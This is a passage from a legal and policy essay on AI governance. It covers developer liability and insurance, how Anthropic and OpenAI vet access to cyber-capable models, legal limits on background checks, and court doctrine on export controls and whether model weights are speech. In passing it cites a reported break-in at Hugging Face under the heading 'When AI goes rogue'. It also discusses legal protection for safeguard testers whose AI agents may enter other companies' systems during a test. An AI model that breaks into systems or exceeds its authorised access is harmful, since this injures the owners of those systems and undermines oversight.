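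These rules could lead a purely self-interested developer to monitor its users less, because monitoring produces evidence that plaintiffs can later use against it. A developer that publishes its weights and does not monitor how they are used has little to disclose.

### What needs a legislature

State courts can create a duty of care without a statute, as California's did for therapists. But they do it one case at a time, after someone has been hurt, and courts in other states may decide differently. A legislature can specify in advance which signs of danger a company must report, to whom and how quickly. OpenAI's own policy is to notify the police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A lower threshold would catch more attackers, but it would also send police to the homes of people who are writing fiction or are in distress.

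Congress already requires online services to report one kind of content, child sexual abuse material, when they become aware of it. They do not have to search for it, and they are protected from most lawsuits over their reports. For threats of violence, federal privacy law permits but does not require disclosure when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury.

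A safe harbour would protect a company from liability if it met set conditions, such as vetting customers for high-risk tools and reporting serious misuse. This could correct the incentive to ignore misuse. Copyright law has had a similar safe harbour since 1998, which lets online services avoid liability for users' infringement if, among other things, they cut off repeat offenders. But after *Cox*, Justice Sotomayor wrote that internet providers have little reason to keep complying, because they no longer face a realistic risk of liability without the safe harbour. Congress would have the same problem with AI if courts decided that developers owed no duty.

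People who test an AI system's safeguards in good faith need protection from several parties. The developer can promise not to sue them, and the Justice Department can tell its prosecutors not to charge them. Neither step binds a state prosecutor or another company whose systems an AI agent enters during the test. Only a statute could bind them all, and it would have to exclude people who first claim to be researchers after they are caught.

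Compulsory insurance also requires a law. The usual model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and in return caps their total liability. Insurers could charge more to AI companies with weak safeguards. But they have little history for pricing a catastrophe, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

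### Could liability replace licensing?

Supporters of liability argue that companies will take precautions if they have to pay for the harm they cause. A company knows more about its model than any official does, and can choose the cheapest effective safeguard. No company has to wait for approval, so newcomers don't need contacts in Washington. Courts also work largely in public. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases refused to keep a blanket seal on the shooter's conversations, while the government's framework for reviewing new models remains secret.

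The main reply is that damages cannot deter a harm larger than the company can pay for. Leaving aside legal costs, a company's expected payment is:

expected payment = probability of the harm × the smaller of (the harm, the company's assets)

If a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $5 billion a year to society (1% of $500 billion). If the company that made the model has only $20 billion to lose, the safeguard saves it only $200 million a year (1% of $20 billion). A company that considers only its liability will not buy the safeguard if it costs $1 billion a year. The actual saving is even smaller, because some victims cannot identify the source of an attack or prove causation, and others choose not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue OpenAI over the July break-in, according to the Independent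 Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts get around this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, so that companies would pay for the large risk while they still could. Courts now generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has limited their size relative to the actual injury, so the proposal would need a substantial change in the law. It also depends on such a case occurring before a disaster does.

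Licensing also has weaknesses, since officials can misjudge a model and a licence does not compensate victims. The argument for liability is fairly strong for fraud, defamation and most cyberattacks, where a large developer can afford the damages. It is weak for an engineered pandemic, and for any small company whose model could do damage far beyond its assets. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between damages and assets, but insurers would then in effect be licensing models, because a developer that could not find an insurer would be unable to release its model.

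## Who may vet the people who use and run these systems?

A company does not need a statute to vet its own customers, because nobody has a general right to buy access to a model. It can ask for a passport, a business registration or a reference, and turn away anyone who refuses. But it cannot search the FBI's criminal files or the government's terrorism watchlist. Congress has opened the criminal files to some industries, such as banking and nuclear power, but not to AI developers.

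### How the companies choose

Developers vet people partly because they cannot yet judge requests well enough. The same request for a working exploit may come from a thief or from a bank's security team. Anthropic said it was restricting its Mythos-class models because it did not have safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse and, as far as it knew, neither did any other developer.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced in April, gave Mythos Preview by invitation to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Open-source maintainers could apply, but the announcement gave no criteria for admission. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that in early June the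 company expanded the group to more than 200 companies and governments.

Both leading developers now take applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October, and OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two:

| Tier | What it allows | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response and similar work | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, or business registration |
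| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Also proof of past testing work, and a statement that the organisation does background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | The same work on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a joint review with the US government |
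| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work | Individuals and organisations | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on the strongest models, and special cyber models | Organisations | OpenAI's review of identity, intended use and risk |

Anthropic publishes detailed standards for the middle tier. A security testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a redacted sample of recent work. Members of Project Glasswing move straight into the highest tier.

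Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check and a bank-style "know your customer" check for individuals. The security key is meant to stop a criminal from taking over the account of someone who has already passed these checks.

These checks establish who the applicant is and, for organisations, what work they do, but they reveal much less about the individual employees who use the models. In the upper tiers, the customer attests that it does background checks and decides which staff get access, so Anthropic has largely delegated the vetting of individuals. Resale would weaken the checks further, so OpenAI forbids customers to pass Daybreak access on to anyone else. Anthropic lets an approved security firm use the models for its clients, but only if the firm's own staff review the results and the clients never prompt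 the model.

Rejected applicants have little recourse. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days and keeps the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also discloses there that it made a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and told those users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

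OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and describes them as an addition to the technical safeguards. This is sensible, because vetting is a one-time check and a customer can change afterwards.

### The government's trusted partners

In June 2026 the government also began to choose users. It exempted a list of partners from its export order against Anthropic, and OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers that officials had approved. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, objected: "No law. No process. No oversight" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

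The next month CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was taking over from the companies in choosing early users. One unnamed source expected every partner to need explicit government approval. A person familiar with GOLD EAGLE, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, said it would put the White House in charge of which companies got new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. CNBC thought the future of Project Glasswing and Daybreak was in doubt.

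The companies have since expanded their programmes. Under the published terms, the government takes part only in Anthropic's highest tier, and both companies otherwise describe the decision about who gets access as their own. Reports that the government has taken over vetting seem better supported for the period before a model's release. According to the government's own index of records, officials "cleared" the partners who would get the model early.

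Nobody has published criteria for that group. In August De Mooy estimated its size at about 100 organisations and called the arrangement an industrial policy without accountability that smaller firms and researchers would never have the standing to negotiate. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although companies outside the administration did not know how the list worked. RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but objects that nobody knows who sets them, by what criteria, or what recourse an excluded organisation has.

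The case for letting officials choose among applicants depends on officials checking them against what the government knows. A developer naturally favours its biggest customers, and it may not know that a respectable-looking applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service, while the government might. Nothing public shows whether officials make these checks. If they only decide which companies seem important, they add little that developers could not do themselves, and they create an opportunity to reward political friends.

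### Records that a company cannot search

Section 534 of title 28 of the U.S. Code requires the attorney general to collect criminal records and exchange them with authorised officials of federal, state, tribal and local governments, but it does not list ordinary private companies as recipients.

This caution goes back to a case from the 1960s. Police in Los Angeles arrested Dale Menard on suspicion of burglary, held him for two days and released him without charge, but the FBI kept a record of the arrest. Menard sued, and in *Menard v. Mitchell* (1971) a federal judge held that the statute did not let the FBI give arrest records to state and local agencies for job and licence checks. An arrest does not prove guilt, but an employer who sees one on record may still reject the applicant.

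Congress restored the practice the next year in Public Law 92-544, which allows the FBI to share records with federally chartered or insured banks. State and local officials may also receive them for employment and licensing if a state statute provides for the check and the attorney general approves. Under the Justice Department's criteria, the state law must require fingerprints and specify whom it covers, and the results must go to a public agency.

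A state legislature, like Congress, could authorise the use of FBI criminal records to vet people who work with AI systems. California, for example, could require a licence for anyone who handles the weights of a powerful model, and have a state agency check applicants with the FBI. The agency would see the applicant's record, but the developer would learn only whether the applicant had passed.

Nuclear power shows how a federal version can work. The Atomic Energy Act requires plant operators to fingerprint people who will have unescorted access, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may share the FBI's results with the operator. The Act also gives workers the right to correct and explain their records before a final decision against them. A company that buys a private background check cannot get the FBI's records this way. Individuals can request their own FBI records, but the bureau provides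 them mainly for review and correction, and a dishonest applicant could alter the copy before giving it to the company.

The terrorism watchlist is closed for a different reason, mainly executive policy. The government generally refuses to confirm or deny that someone is on it, because a suspect who learned of a listing could change his behaviour. But in a 2019 court case, the government acknowledged that more than 1,400 private entities had some access, such as hospitals and universities with their own police or security forces. A 2003 presidential directive also required the Department of Homeland Security to write guidelines for private screening that matters to national safety. A president could therefore probably arrange watchlist checks for AI developers without Congress, but an applicant rejected by mistake would have great difficulty finding out why.

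Other lists are public. Any developer can, and in practice must, compare its customers' names with the Treasury's sanctions list and the Commerce Department's lists of restricted companies. These checks catch known offenders who use their own names.

### Checking the staff who can reach the weights

An engineer who can copy a model's weights is a bigger risk than almost any customer. The customer works through safeguards and leaves a record on the developer's servers, but the engineer could take the whole model and run it without the safeguards or the record. Developers don't need a statute to limit how many people have such access, require two people to approve a transfer, and record every attempt, but checking the engineer's past is harder.

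An employer can pay a background-check firm to search public court records, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act governs how it does so. The employer must tell the applicant about the check in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of the applicant's rights. The reporting firm must investigate disputed entries, usually within 30 days. The applicant can use this process to correct a mistake, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name, but has no right to the job.

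The Act also covers customers if a developer buys reports on their character or criminal history. The developer would need a lawful purpose for each report and would have to tell a rejected customer which firm supplied it. The Act probably doesn't cover checking that a passport is genuine. A developer that ran deeper checks on individuals would find it harder to refuse those people an explanation.

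Other laws restrict how companies may vet staff and users. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, forbids most employers from asking about convictions before making a conditional offer, and requires them to consider how each conviction relates to the job. A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff. Disability law bars employers from asking about an applicant's mental health before an offer. Companies that scan faces to verify identity must also comply with Illinois's biometric privacy law, which requires written consent and lets people sue.

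A developer cannot use security clearances to vet all its staff. The government grants clearances to people who need access to classified information, usually for a government contract, and commercial model weights are not classified. Staff on classified projects may hold a clearance, but an engineer who maintains the servers for ordinary customers cannot get one.

### Foreign employees and the ban on citizenship discrimination

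A developer worried about espionage might want to allow only American citizens near its weights, but this is probably illegal unless the government requires it. Section 1324b of title 8 forbids most employers from rejecting or firing people because of their citizenship status. It protects citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not engineers on temporary work visas. The section allows such discrimination when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. An official's informal request does not clearly qualify, so a developer that agreed to a citizens-only rule as part of a voluntary scheme would be taking a legal risk.

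Export law makes almost the same distinction, because ECRA's definition of "foreign persons" excludes permanent residents and the other protected groups. A company that followed that definition exactly when applying the June order would therefore have had a good defence to a discrimination claim.

The two laws conflict when a company acts hastily or reads an order too broadly. RUSI quotes the June instruction as covering "any foreign national", including "foreign national Anthropic employees". In ordinary speech, a French citizen with a green card is a foreign national. A developer that dismisses her because of the order may have broken the discrimination law, but one that leaves access open to a colleague who turns out to have a temporary visa may have committed an export violation. Anthropic did not have to choose because it turned off the models for everyone.

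Employers have misapplied export rules when vetting workers before. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had unnecessarily required permanent residents to show foreign passports. The department also sued SpaceX that year, alleging that the company had wrongly claimed that export rules kept it from hiring refugees and people with asylum. The Trump administration dropped the case in 2025.

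Section 1324b covers hiring and firing but not everyday assignments, so moving an engineer to another project is legally safer than dismissing her. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers working conditions too, and it forbids discrimination by national origin. An employer could violate it by treating a Canadian citizen as Chinese because she was born in Shanghai, when the Commerce Department goes by her most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

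Excluding foreigners can also make a model less safe. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes the effect on tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons. Many of the best specialists are Canadian or European, and showing one of them an unpublished answer about weaponising a pathogen may count as a deemed export. A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish testing within weeks, so they are tempted to use only Americans or to test less. The Commerce Department's rules require no licence for some biological technology going to 43 mostly allied countries, but the State Department's stricter arms rules have no such allowance.

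Bloomfield and colleagues propose a licensing exception for approved testing organisations that screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. Officials could create it by regulation. They might limit it to specialists from low-risk countries, so nationality would still matter, but a company would no longer have to wait for a licence in each case.

Customers also have a little protection. A Reconstruction-era civil rights law, now section 1981 of title 42, guarantees equal rights to make contracts, and some courts have applied it to private discrimination against non-citizens. A developer that refused every non-citizen living in the United States, without an order to do so, might have to defend that in court.

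### How the law vets people who handle pathogens

The closest statutory model for AI comes from biology. In 1995 an Ohio man with white supremacist connections, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by mail, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. Congress regulated transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in 1996. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it also regulated possession and the people involved.

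The system now works like this:

1. **Registration.** A laboratory registers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. It lists the pathogens, the rooms, the purpose of the work and every person who will have access. Possessing a listed pathogen without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.
2. **Application.** Each person sends the FBI a form and a set of fingerprints.
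3. **Risk assessment.** The FBI searches criminal, immigration and national security databases. It sends its findings to the health or agriculture department, which makes the decision.
4. **Mandatory refusal.** The department must refuse anyone in a list of categories that Congress wrote. These include people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, as well as fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and people with a dishonourable discharge from the military. They also include foreigners who are in the country unlawfully, and nationals of countries designated as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.
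5. **Discretionary refusal.** The department may refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of working for a foreign power.
6. **Renewal.** An approval lasts at most three years, and the department can revoke it sooner.
7. **Appeal.** A rejected person has 180 days to appeal in writing to the department, and can then go to court. The government may show a judge secret evidence that the applicant does not see.

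Almost none of this could be done by agreement. The statute gives access to the records, makes a refusal binding on every laboratory in the country, and lets the rejected person appeal. A developer that turns someone away can do none of these things, and the applicant can try a competitor.

The system for vetting scientists who work with anthrax would work fairly well for staff with access to model weights and for the small teams that test power grids, because these people are few and their employers already know them. It also compares well with the June export order. It lets a Canadian scientist work with anthrax in an American laboratory after passing an FBI check, whereas the order kept Canadians from using Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June, even for routine tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

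Congress would have to rewrite the barred categories. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the switch that stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. Two years later he pleaded guilty to writing banking malware when he was younger. A rule copied from the pathogen law would bar him for life from the tools that defenders use, and he is not the only good security researcher with a conviction. A better rule might consider how old and how relevant the offence is, as California already requires employers to do.

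A clean record is also weak evidence of good intentions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens have also had to assess whether staff are suitable and watch for warning signs after they start work. For an AI company, the equivalent is to keep monitoring people after they pass vetting.

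### Chemical plants and cloud customers

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the federal programme for high-risk chemical plants, divided vetting between companies and government. A plant checked the identity, criminal history and right to work of people with access to its sensitive areas, then sent their names to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which compared them with the terrorism watchlist. CISA did not routinely tell the plant about a match, and could pass it to investigators instead. This kept the watchlist secret, and companies did not have to interpret a listing.

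The statute expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. CISA, which had been checking roughly 9,000 new names a month, had to stop. Plants could still verify passports and buy criminal background checks, because those never depended on the programme. The only part they could not replace was the watchlist search. An AI vetting system that depended on a temporary statute would have the same weakness. Developers would need to know in advance whether people already approved could keep their access if the law lapsed.

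The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for cloud companies aimed only to identify customers. American providers would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and verify the customer's identity. They would have to make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department based the proposal on the president's emergency powers under IEEPA, so the proposal needed no new statute, but it covered only foreigners.

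A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so in practice Americans would have had to answer questions too. The rule would mainly have helped police who had traced an attack to a rented server and wanted to know who paid for it. It would not have helped a provider judge whether a customer was dangerous. A provider could collect the same details voluntarily, but its customers could then move to a competitor that asked fewer questions.

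### What happens when a million people apply

Even a very accurate screening system makes mostly false accusations when the people it looks for are rare. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply for a model with fewer safeguards, and 100 of them are malicious. The system flags 90% of the malicious applicants and only 1% of the honest ones:

malicious applicants flagged = 90% × 100 = 90

honest applicants flagged = 1% × 999,900 = 9,999

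share of flags that are correct = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Screening at these rates flags about 111 honest people for every malicious person it catches, and ten malicious people still get in. The rates are invented, and real ones could easily be worse. Developers know of few attackers they could test a screening method on, and a spy with a real job and a clean record may look exactly like an honest applicant.

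A system like this needs appeals. A flag justifies having a person review the case, but it would be a very poor reason to refuse someone permanently or report them to the police. If each review takes two hours, about 10,000 reviews would take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people, which a large developer can afford. But the reviewer needs information that the first check did not have, for example from a call to the applicant's employer. A reviewer with only the same data will tend either to confirm the machine's mistakes or to approve everyone. Approving everyone would be correct 99% of the time, but it would also let through the people the check is meant to stop.

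If the second review is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it leaves 81 malicious and about 100 honest people flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags are correct. But it also clears nine malicious people whom the first review had caught.

Letting rejected applicants reapply creates another weakness. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of passing each time, he would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Attempts are not really independent, since the same false document should fail twice. But an attacker can return with a different document, and Anthropic's seven-day wait would let him try ten times in about two months. A developer that wants to treat honest applicants fairly needs to keep enough information about rejected applicants to recognise them, which creates a privacy problem.

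Screening fewer people helps more than small improvements in accuracy. Suppose the developer gives the million ordinary users a model with full safeguards and vets only the 10,000 who ask for the riskiest abilities. If 20 of those applicants are malicious, the same system flags 18 of them and about 100 honest applicants. Roughly one flag in seven is now correct, and the developer can put ten times as much effort into each case with a tenth of the total effort. The tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI and the limits of 75 and 25 users follow this logic. The approach depends on the safeguards for everyone else, because the other 80 malicious people can still use the safeguarded model.

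### People who run open weights

All of these methods require someone who can refuse access, and nobody can do that once an open-weight model has been released. The government's voluntary framework does not try to solve this problem. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, on why a scheme that relies on cooperation leaves out the leading Chinese models: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

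A law could still require checks on users by the hosting platforms and cloud companies through which MacCarthy would enforce a ban. A platform could ask for identification before a download, but one person who passed could send the files to everyone else. A customer-identification rule for cloud companies would at least give investigators a name. But providers often cannot see which model a customer is running, and a customer who doesn't want to be identified can rent from a company abroad. A criminal group that owns a few suitable servers would not face any check.

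## What limits do the courts set on these powers?

A company that challenges a government power over AI can argue that no statute grants the power, or that the Constitution would forbid it even if one did. Congress can answer the first argument by passing a clearer law. It has to write a different kind of law to answer the second, and sometimes no law can overcome the constitutional objection. The first argument is stronger against the export order of June 2026. The second matters most for open-weight models and laws about dangerous information.

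### Judges now read statutes for themselves

For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring companies had sued over a rule that could make them pay up to $710 a day for federal observers on their boats. The statute allowed the observers but did not say this fishery had to pay for them. The Court held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, even when it is unclear.

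*Loper Bright* leaves agencies some room. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and a judge then mainly checks that the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion. Judges may also give weight to an agency's view, particularly one it has held consistently. A court deciding whether a foreigner's use of a model is an export would therefore have more reason to give weight to the cloud computing opinions BIS issued between 2009 and 2014 than to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 2026.

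A challenger would have trouble using *Loper Bright* against an export control, however. The Court based the decision on the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that tells judges to decide questions of law, and ECRA exempts export controls from that part. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that this exemption put the Commerce Department's rule on 3D-printed gun files beyond ordinary review. A company can still argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers, but in a 2025 case about nuclear waste the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Constitutional claims are easier to bring, because courts assume that Congress wants them heard unless it clearly says otherwise. A developer might therefore get a fuller hearing on a free speech claim than on an argument about what "export" means, even if the free speech claim is weaker.

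### The tariff case

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in 2022 to block a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people, and again in 2023 when it held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let the government cancel $430 billion of debt.

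The leading case is now the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs of at least 10% on all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. He relied on IEEPA, a statute that lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. Small businesses and 12 states sued.

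The Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The statute's long list of powers never mentions them. In statutes that do delegate tariff power, Congress names it and sets limits, such as a 15% cap or a 150-day deadline. The government also could not identify any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

The justices agreed much less about the doctrine:

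| Justices | Does IEEPA authorise tariffs? | Does the major questions doctrine apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | No | Yes, and emergencies are no exception |
| Gorsuch | No | Yes, at least where the president has no independent constitutional power over the subject |
| Barrett | No | Yes, but only as part of reading a statute sensibly in context |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | No need for it, because ordinary reading gives the same answer |
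| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | No, because this is a foreign affairs case, and the statute is clear enough anyway |

Justice Kagan's opinion shows how much a court can decide by reading a statute in the ordinary way. IEEPA combines nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of transaction, which gives 99 possible powers. She found that a power to tax imports would be the only one of them that raises revenue.

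Justices Gorsuch and Barrett disagree about how clearly Congress must delegate a major power. According to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, Gorsuch thinks the doctrine goes beyond ordinary interpretation and protects Congress's lawmaking power. Barrett would accept "less obvious" clues that Congress meant to delegate such a power. Only three justices relied on the doctrine, so no majority of the Court has yet applied it to a foreign affairs statute.

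### Could a licensing scheme rest on export law?

If the Commerce Department used ECRA to require developers to get a licence before letting any foreigner use a powerful new model, nearly every public release would need government approval. This is because developers cannot reliably tell foreign users from Americans, as Anthropic found in June.

The government would have a better case than it had on tariffs, because ECRA expressly provides for licences, while IEEPA never mentions tariffs. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, also notes that Congress passed ECRA to replace 17 years of reliance on emergency powers, and tied it to categories of controlled items and review by several agencies. The president also has some constitutional authority of his own over military matters, which could support controls on technology with clear military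 uses. A model that can break into a well-defended network has clearer military uses than most commercial software.

National security also makes judges cautious. In his dissent in the tariff case, Justice Kavanaugh argued that Congress writes foreign affairs statutes broadly to give presidents flexibility. He cited cases going back to the 1930s, including Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case. Chief Justice Roberts's reply dealt mainly with tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress alone, and left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that involve foreign affairs.

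The challengers' best argument is that this would in effect be a licence to do business at home. Del Terzo points out that the president has no inherent power to stop a private company from selling civilian products abroad, so if ECRA does not cover the scheme, he has no other authority for it. The scheme's novelty would also count against the government. Roberts found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in half a century, and Just Security noted in June that the controls on Anthropic were also "unprecedented". The government would also be building a licensing system for a whole industry on a small provision that lets it send one company a private notice.

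Courts also defer to the government more on some national security questions than on others. A judge would probably accept the Commerce Secretary's assessment that Russian intelligence might use a model, because judges have no good way to check it. But whether typing a question into a chatbot is an "export" depends on what the word means, and judges consider themselves at least as qualified as the secretary to decide that.

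If the three dissenters in the tariff case sided with the government, it would need two of the other six justices. It could probably get them for a rule requiring a licence to send weights to named countries. It would probably lose if it required a licence for every American release, and the three justices who avoided the doctrine could rule against it by reading an export statute as covering only exports. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise conclude that under the doctrine Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could approve models for release. Their paper came out of a mentoring project, and its publisher's page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes it as "a starting point for future work".

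A court may never decide the question. Importers had paid the tariffs and could prove their losses in dollars. But companies under export controls, as Del Terzo observes, tend to avoid lawsuits that would attract more attention from their regulator.

### Is a file of weights speech?

If Congress passed a law that plainly required a licence to publish model weights, a developer could no longer argue that the government lacked statutory authority to require one. The developer could still argue that the law violated the First Amendment, which bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech".

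The outcome would depend on how closely judges examined the law. If the law restricts speech because of the speech's content, they apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that it has a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. If the law has another aim and burdens speech only incidentally, they apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a restriction that does not burden much more speech than necessary. A law that doesn't affect speech needs only a rational basis, which almost every law has.

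#### What courts have held about code

The first cases came from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department treated both as needing an export licence and refused to grant one. Bernstein sued, and the trial judge ruled that source code, which programmers write and read, was speech, and suggested that the ones and zeros a computer runs were speech too.

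In 1999 a federal appeals court also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. By then the Commerce Department had taken over regulation of encryption exports, and the court found that its licensing rules let officials hold up publication indefinitely without clear criteria. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the court issued a new decision, so the most famous ruling that "code is speech" has no legal force.

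In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an Ohio law professor, Peter Junger, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export licensing rule was valid. A year later, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

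In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files it had posted for making a 3D-printed plastic pistol. In 2016 an appeals court voted two to one against suspending the ban while the company's lawsuit continued. The majority thought the risk to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the company, since nobody could recall the files once foreigners had them. The dissenting judge thought the files were speech. The government settled in 2018, so the case never produced a ruling on the question. The majority's reasoning would apply well to open weights, which are just as hard to recall.

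#### Weights as expression and weights as function

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are mostly functional. A programmer can read a few lines of Python and understand the idea behind them, but even an expert learns almost nothing from looking at billions of weights without running the model or analysing it with other software. Weights are instructions to a machine, much like the ones and zeros that the appeals court in Bernstein's case declined to protect.

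He also borrows an objection to *Junger* from the law professor Orin Kerr, who argues that anything can teach people about itself. Handing someone a padlock is a very good way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. Mark and Scher agree about weights, but they think the training algorithms probably are protected, because engineers write them in readable text and discuss them with one another.

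The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told the Commerce Department that policy on open models may need tailoring to satisfy the First Amendment. In a joint comment they led, CDT and Mozilla warned that export controls on publishing model weights could unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. Researchers publish weights so that others can test their findings, and a scientist would not normally lose the right to publish data because reading it requires a computer.

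A more promising argument starts from what models do. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, because people have a right to play it, even though nobody reads its machine code. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink express nothing. A chatbot produces text that people read, and many use it to write. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, who in June urged lawyers to look beyond "code is speech" for cases showing that creating and using a leading model is protected expression. Ball stressed the word "language" in "large language model".

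Ball had been more doubtful two years earlier. His newsletter article *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* (2024) examined *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about state laws on how social media companies moderate posts. Justice Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets a language model decide what is "hateful". Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch raised similar questions, and Ball counted eight of the nine justices as somewhat sceptical that AI decisions are speech. These were passing remarks about AI that sorts other people's posts. A person who uses a chatbot to write an essay has a stronger claim to free-speech protection.

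The functional view seems right about the file itself, to the extent that weights are unreadable and people want them mostly to run them. But the First Amendment still matters, because a ban on weights also stops people from using the model to read, write and do research. Rozenshtein accepts that users might object on this ground, but answers that most can use a model through the cloud without its weights. That answer holds only as long as some company is willing to host the model and serve them. Courts would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at hacking or weapons ability, and strict scrutiny to one aimed at a model's opinions.

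#### What the TikTok case adds

The Supreme Court showed in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025) how it might review such a law. Courts had blocked an earlier TikTok ban issued under IEEPA because that statute exempts informational materials. Congress then passed a 2024 statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the new law affected free speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it unanimously. It accepted that keeping the Chinese government from collecting data on 170 million American users was an important interest unrelated to what those users said.

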